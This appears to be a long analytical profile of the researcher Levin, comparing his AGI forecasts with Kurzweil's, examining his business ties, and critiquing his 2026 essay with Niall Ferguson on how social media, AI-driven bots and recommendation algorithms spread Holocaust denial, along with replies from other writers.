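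Two months after the essay appeared, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. If they are right, Levin's forecast was about three years too late. But if he still uses the 2020 definition, which covers every cognitive domain, whether a system counts as AGI depends on its weakest abilities. AGI Society found that nobody had tested GPT-6 Astra directly on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, the model's score rose from 62.7% in the standard set-up to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

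Kurzweil anticipated this kind of unevenness. He argues that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. In his view, by the time AI matches people at everything, it will be far better than the best people at most things. Huang and Brockman could therefore have good reason to be impressed even though Levin's forecast remained open. But Levin has not said what result would settle it, whereas Kurzweil has at least agreed on rules with Kapor.

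### Risks and benefits

Levin's fullest public statement on the dangers of advanced AI is the description of his March 2026 talk for St John's College, Cambridge, *Superintelligent AI: Catastrophic Risk and Existential Hope*. Jess Gorman, another member of the college, interviewed him. The college said the talk would cover the "profound dangers" if bad actors misused superintelligence or if it escaped human control, and how breakthroughs in medicine and materials science could make people healthier and richer. No recording appears to be public, so it is not known how likely Levin thinks these outcomes are.

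Kurzweil agrees that the risks are real, and writes that humanity may not survive if society handles the coming changes badly. In person he tends to be more reassuring. When the Barcelona moderator asked whether people would lose control of AI, he replied that information online was becoming more positive and that better ways of solving problems appear along with the problems. His answer did not explain how anyone would control a system more intelligent than its makers.

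Part of the reason may be that Kurzweil expects AI to become an extension of people, not a competitor. But he predicts that AI will match or exceed humans in 2029 and that people will connect their brains to it only in the 2030s. For at least a few years, people would have to control superhuman systems without such a connection, which is the problem Levin studies.

Levin and Kurzweil expect AI to bring benefits in the same fields. Kurzweil mainly argues that computers can simulate biology and so test far more possibilities than a laboratory can. He told Science Friday that scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted 200 million in 2022. He also says Moderna used AI to search several billion options and choose its Covid vaccine in two days. But testing that vaccine on people took most of 2020, so even if AI makes drug design very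 fast, new drugs may take much longer to become available.

### Articles, lectures and other posts

Levin's biographical notes list commentary in the *Wall Street Journal*, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, and Singularity University's adds the *Washington Post*, but none gives titles or dates. His two known *Wall Street Journal* articles, from 2010 and 2013, are about famine relief and piracy. The other commentary may be about AI, and "commentary" could also mean that reporters quoted him. The notes are equally brief about his lectures at institutions including Georgetown University, the US Naval War College and the research organization RAND.

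Levin is senior adviser for AI at Greenmantle and a fellow at the Yorktown Institute, which says he also advises the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. Singularity University lists him as an expert, but it is less independent than it looks because Kurzweil and Diamandis founded it.

Levin also advises Subsense, a Palo Alto company developing a brain-computer interface, which lets a brain and a computer exchange signals. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), the user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then control the particles inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million. It is still experimenting on mice, so a product is years away at best.

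Kurzweil joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. Subsense (2026) announced that he would consider how the technology could develop beyond its first medical uses. It also called him a principal researcher at Google, although Levin writes in his notes that Kurzweil was Google's chief futurist only until 2025. The two statements conflict unless Kurzweil gave up the chief futurist role and remained a researcher there.

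Subsense would benefit if investors believed Kurzweil's forecast that people will soon connect their brains to AI. So would Beyond Imagination, a robotics company Kurzweil co-founded. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ray Kurzweil's humanoid robot startup in talks for $100 million investment* (2025) reported that a funding round would value the robotics company at $500 million. Levin analyses humanoid robotics for Kurzweil but has no known role in Beyond Imagination. It is not known whether he receives fees or shares from Subsense.

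These interests have little bearing on Levin's date for AGI, which does not depend on brain implants or robots. His main jobs matter more. Kurzweil's reputation rests heavily on his prediction that AGI will arrive by 2029, so it would be awkward for an employee of his to publicly expect it in 2050. Greenmantle's clients also have more reason to pay for advice on AI if they think it will change the world soon. There is no sign that either job has altered what Levin says, but both give him an interest in predicting that AGI will come soon.

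The ties matter more for claims about merging with machines, and readers are not always told about them. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) identified Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense when it printed his argument that expanding the mind with technology is "the definition of humans". Alongside this, it included a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that someone who changes their brain too much may no longer be the same person. The St John's notice for Levin's talk mentioned Greenmantle and Yorktown but not Subsense, perhaps because he had not yet joined.

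## The 2026 essay with Niall Ferguson on AI and Holocaust denial

In *The Death of History*, which the American news site The Free Press published on 15 July 2026, Niall Ferguson and Levin argue that social media and AI have left historians unable to stop Holocaust denial. The essay is mainly about AI that people already use every day, whereas most of Levin's research for Kurzweil concerns what AI will do in the future. The Swiss magazine *Schweizer Monat* published a German version in August under both names, titled *Wir Historiker haben versagt* ("We historians have failed").

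Ferguson opens the essay in the first person, describing his career and admitting that he "failed utterly" to make people learn from the past. He then brings in Levin, as a scholar of technology, to help explain why. Levin probably supplied much of the material on AI, but the essay does not attribute particular ideas to him.

### Why historians can't refute a short video

Ferguson and Levin write that from the 1960s to the 2000s, Holocaust deniers imitated scholarship, publishing journals and thick books that disputed particular facts, such as how the crematoria in the death camps worked. Historians could check those claims, and courts could rule on them. When the British writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt and Penguin Books for libel, the historians Richard Evans and Christopher Browning showed how his books distorted the evidence, and Irving lost the case in 2000.

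In the late 2010s, podcasters dropped the footnotes. One example in the essay is Darryl Cooper, whom the broadcaster Tucker Carlson praised as a historian in late 2024. Cooper went straight to moral conclusions, such as calling Churchill the main villain of the Second World War. When scholars challenged them, such podcasters usually conceded some Nazi crimes and said they were only asking questions.

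The younger broadcasters who followed mostly question whether the killing was wrong, or treat it as a joke, rather than dispute the facts. Nick Fuentes, a far-right streamer, is the main example. In December 2025 the interviewer Piers Morgan confronted him with his record of denial, and Fuentes answered sarcastically that at least six million Jews had died, so Morgan could not rebut him with the correct figure. Clips of Fuentes mocking Morgan spread widely, and Ferguson and Levin think millions of viewers saw a young outsider beating an older broadcaster. Some of the shortest videos last five to nine seconds and show only a gesture or an image, so they contain no claim for a historian to check.

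Recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, spread this material. Platforms train them to increase engagement, meaning watch time, likes, comments and shares. Angry replies count too, so people who object to a video help it reach others. Most large platforms have banned Fuentes, but they still carry clips of him and reactions to those clips.

People also use AI to make some of the content. Since 2024, they have used it to translate Hitler's speeches into English in an imitation of his voice. Not everyone who makes such content is an antisemite. In the September 2026 issue of Digital Hate Review, Mykola Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova describe a wave of fake concentration camp images from summer 2025, apparently made to earn money from platforms' payment schemes.

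The last step in the argument concerns bots, which are accounts run by software. Older bots could post only stock images, but newer ones read other people's comments and write relevant, emotional replies. To a young viewer, hundreds of approving comments look like general agreement. That makes the message seem acceptable, and real people begin to join in, some under their own names. Ferguson and Levin think society might survive Fuentes and his imitators if users met only real people online.

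Much depends on how many of the commenters are bots, and the essay has the least evidence on this point. Ferguson and Levin list suspicious signs, including near-identical profiles, and photos that detection software flags as probably AI-generated. They don't estimate how common such accounts are, and they say that many belong to poorly paid people in troll farms. If most of the approval came from sincere users, removing the bots would reduce the number of comments without making the rest less hostile.

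### The figures from X

The essay's largest numbers come from *A Home for Hate*, a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with the Jewish Council for Public Affairs. The researchers searched X for English-language posts from February 2024 through January 2025 that contained words associated with antisemitism. After removing reposts, they had 1.1 million posts, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o model labelled 679,584 as antisemitic. The researchers also labelled 5,000 posts by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 85% of the time. If 15% of its antisemitic labels were wrong, the total includes about 100,000 posts that are not antisemitic, though the model will also have missed some that are.

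Those posts received 193 million views, an average of about 280 each. The true total is higher, because the researchers had no view counts for posts that nobody had liked or answered. Ten accounts wrote only 675 of the posts but collected 32% of all the likes.

Holocaust denial made up 6% of the posts and received 20.9 million views, or about 480 per post, well above the average. This could be because X's algorithm favoured denial or because users liked it more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate acknowledges that it could not separate these explanations without X's own data, so the study does not confirm the essay's claim that algorithms are responsible.

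The evidence on corrections is stronger. X relies on Community Notes, which users write and which appear under a post once enough other users vote for them. Elon Musk, who owns X, had said that notes could correct Holocaust denial immediately. The researchers found a visible note on only two of the 100 most-viewed denial posts. Ferguson and Levin add that posts with notes received about 78% of their views before the note appeared. This figure comes from four posts, two of which were about other conspiracy theories, so it is weak evidence of how quickly notes usually arrive.

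*X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (Swindle, 2025) led with the finding that X had taken some action on 36 of the 300 most-viewed conspiracy posts. The 12% figure probably understates how often X acted, because the study included only posts that had stayed online for at least a month and so left out anything X removed quickly.

These figures also do not match the essay's main argument. The researchers analysed text and could not detect antisemitic images or video. They counted a post as denial if it denied, minimised or distorted the facts, for example by giving a false death toll, which historians can answer. The essay's best numbers therefore measure the older kind of denial, which was still reaching millions of people, and there are no comparable numbers for the short videos that supposedly replaced it.

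### Ten videos and a survey

For video, Ferguson and Levin ran their own experiment. They watched a few right-leaning clips on TikTok, and six of the next ten videos the algorithm showed them were speeches by Hitler. This shows that a user can reach such material very quickly, but not how often that happens. Even if the ten videos were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, and they were not random because the algorithm was responding to one account's behaviour. A much better test would have used several new accounts, including some on which only left-wing or non-political clips were watched for comparison.

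Cregor (2026), in *Instagram accused of ‘pushing pure Nazism’ as Holocaust denial spreads*, reported a similar complaint about Instagram. Luc Bernard, a game designer and Holocaust educator, accused the platform of radicalising young people with pro-Hitler videos that had millions of views. Like the TikTok trial, his accusation is a reason to measure what ordinary users see, but is not itself a measurement.

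Ferguson and Levin cite surveys to show the effect on young people. Among American voters aged 18 to 22, 18% said the Jewish community had had a negative impact on the country, compared with about 6% of those aged 45 and over. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 64% of the "extremely conservative" and 34% of the "extremely liberal" agreed with at least one of a list of antisemitic statements. Older voters who were extremely conservative were not significantly more antisemitic than the electorate as a whole. Ferguson and Levin do not name a pollster or give sample sizes in the text. The sample sizes matter because few people in a national sample are both young and extremely conservative.

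Ferguson and Levin conclude that the effect of Fuentes on the young is "clear". The figures suggest that conservatism alone isn't the cause, since older conservatives don't share the pattern. But any influence that reaches young conservatives more than older ones could produce the same figures, and the essay describes several other broadcasters with large young audiences. Fuentes is also an unlikely reason for a third of very liberal young voters to agree with an antisemitic statement. To link the change to him, researchers would have to ask people whether they watch him and then follow the same people over time, because people who already dislike Jews may be more likely to tune in.

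The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites slightly more direct evidence from its earlier polling, in which American teenagers who used social media heavily were more likely to believe that Jews have too much control over the media, politics and the economy. This links the belief to time online but still doesn't establish which came first.

### Moderation and proof of humanness

Ferguson and Levin first propose better moderation. They say Meta, TikTok and X rely on outdated AI to find forbidden content and invest too little in stronger systems. Simple rules are easy to evade. When TikTok restricted an emoji that antisemites used as a code for Jews, they switched to another. A more capable system might recognise the meaning of a post even after the code changed, though the essay gives no cost or test results for such a system.

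Proof of humanness, a way to show that a real person is behind an online account, would deal with the bots. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people could solve but software could not. AI now solves most of them, and harder puzzles would shut out many elderly and disabled people. Ferguson and Levin expect AI to match human intelligence around the end of the decade. Once it does, tests of ability will stop working, and sites would have to check something else.

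One option is an identity document, such as a passport or Britain's proposed digital BritCard. Such a document would be hard for a bot to fake, but requiring one could end anonymity. A government that could connect every account to a name could find and punish its critics, and Ferguson and Levin think some governments would be tempted to do so.

Ferguson and Levin prefer decentralised systems that use biometrics, or measurements of the body, to recognise people without collecting their names. Such a system might scan a user's iris, convert the scan into a code and check that nobody has registered the same code before. It would then issue a credential that shows a website only that its holder is a unique human. They call the current versions "quite flawed" but don't list the flaws. The main privacy problem is that the system must keep a record to compare new scans with. If that record leaks,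 or if the operator links it to accounts, users lose their anonymity, and they can't change their irises as they would a password. Cryptography can reduce this risk, but people still have to trust whoever makes the scanner.

Neither method proves that the person behind an account wrote its posts. Someone could verify an account and then let AI run it, or sell the credential. Troll-farm workers would also pass, because they are human. The benefit would come from limiting each person to one or a few accounts, so that a worker who now runs 50 no longer could. That would reduce the number of fake accounts but wouldn't affect sincere extremists.

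### Can a top-down solution work?

As the essay's final remedy, Ferguson and Levin want people to stigmatise watching rage bait, content made to provoke anger, as they do littering or smoking indoors. They call its spread a collective action problem, in which a person who watches it also trains the algorithm to show it to friends and neighbours. The 2020 paper also describes the race to AGI as a collective action problem.

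Stigma works best on behaviour that others can see. People can criticise a friend for sharing a video, but they rarely know what the friend watches, and watching is enough to train the algorithm. Disapproval may even help Fuentes, who, according to Ferguson and Levin, appeals to his audience largely by breaking norms they resent.

The essay is also inconsistent about who has to act. Ferguson and Levin blame the platforms for spending too little on moderation AI, which implies that more spending would help. Yet they also say that "no top-down intervention can rescue us", and cite Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, in support. Both can be true if better moderation would reduce the harm without ending people's appetite for anger. But that would be a reason to press the platforms harder, and the essay instead ends by relying on the virtue of citizens.

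The essay's own comparisons weaken this ending. Governments banned smoking in public buildings and fined people for littering, and the stigma grew alongside the laws. Platforms could act just as directly without censorship. They could stop treating angry comments as a reason to promote a video. The essay never discusses this option, though it blames the pursuit of engagement for much of the problem. Platforms could also stop rewarding the worst accounts. Six of the ten antisemitic accounts with the most likes on X had paid for verification, which makes posts more visible, and three sold subscriptions through the platform. These changes would probably cost the companies some revenue, so they may not happen without outside pressure.

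### Replies to the essay

The Free Press asked historians and other writers to respond, among them Deborah Lipstadt, whom Irving had sued, and the commentator Ben Shapiro. The military historian Victor Davis Hanson agreed that AI and social media spread false history faster, but compared them to a modern pump that moves far more water without changing the water. He blamed historians for staying silent, often because they fear online mobs. He urged them to make podcasts and online courses, and to use new technology themselves.

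Hanson's advice suits the podcasters, who make long arguments that a historian could answer in the same form, but it is less help against an eight-second clip. Silence does not explain Ferguson's experience either, since he made more than 30 hours of television documentaries.

The French philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy thought the essay important enough to compare with those of Francis Fukuyama and Samuel Huntington. But in *History Is Not Dead. It Is Under Attack* (2026), he rejects its conclusion, arguing that the battle is only beginning. Samuel Abrams, a professor of politics at Sarah Lawrence College, instead argues in Jewish News' *History preserves the past — memory preserves a people* (2026) that AI and social media exposed an existing weakness, because families, schools and congregations had become worse at passing on memory. Abrams relies on his own experience and gives no data,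 but both his explanation and Ferguson and Levin's could be true, since weak teaching may make young people receptive to hatred while algorithms determine how much of it they see.

The most damaging criticism of the essay's historical account comes from Stephanie Courouble Share, who has studied denial for more than 20 years. In *Have Historians Really Failed in the Fight Against Holocaust Denial?*, Share (2026) objects that deniers were never just isolated cranks, because they had publishers, conferences and sometimes state support, as at a 2006 conference in Tehran. Their organisations still publish, and recently produced an encyclopedia of denial that large online retailers sell. She argues that influencers simplify arguments these groups developed. The false death tolls on X support this, and they are a reason to keep refuting factual claims. Share also rejects the claim that historians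 failed, because their task was to establish what happened, and they did. She agrees with Ferguson and Levin that algorithms and AI have changed how denial spreads.

Levin answered critics in his own newsletter in August 2026. *REMINDER! Mill versus the Algorithm* (Berlinski, 2026) reproduces an introduction in which he wrote that several forms of AI were "converging to supercharge Holocaust denial", and that the *New York Post* and *The Times* of London had adapted the essay. His summary focuses on AI, whereas Hanson, Abrams and Share had mostly responded to Ferguson's admission of failure. None of the three discussed proof of humanness.

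The writer Claire Berlinski then invited Levin to an online symposium, scheduled for 20 September 2026, on John Stuart Mill and whether AI and algorithms should change how people value free speech. He told her that he would prefer a "truth-seeking conversation" to a debate. Her invitation also names his doctoral supervisors at Cambridge, Dennis Grube and Laura Diaz Anadon, who don't appear in his other known biographical notes. Ferguson and Levin accept that Americans have a right to hold odious views and share falsehoods peacefully, but doubt that Mill could have foreseen such a polluted public sphere. Mill argued that people understand the truth better when they have to defend it against error, and a bot that nobody can persuade gives them little chance to do that.
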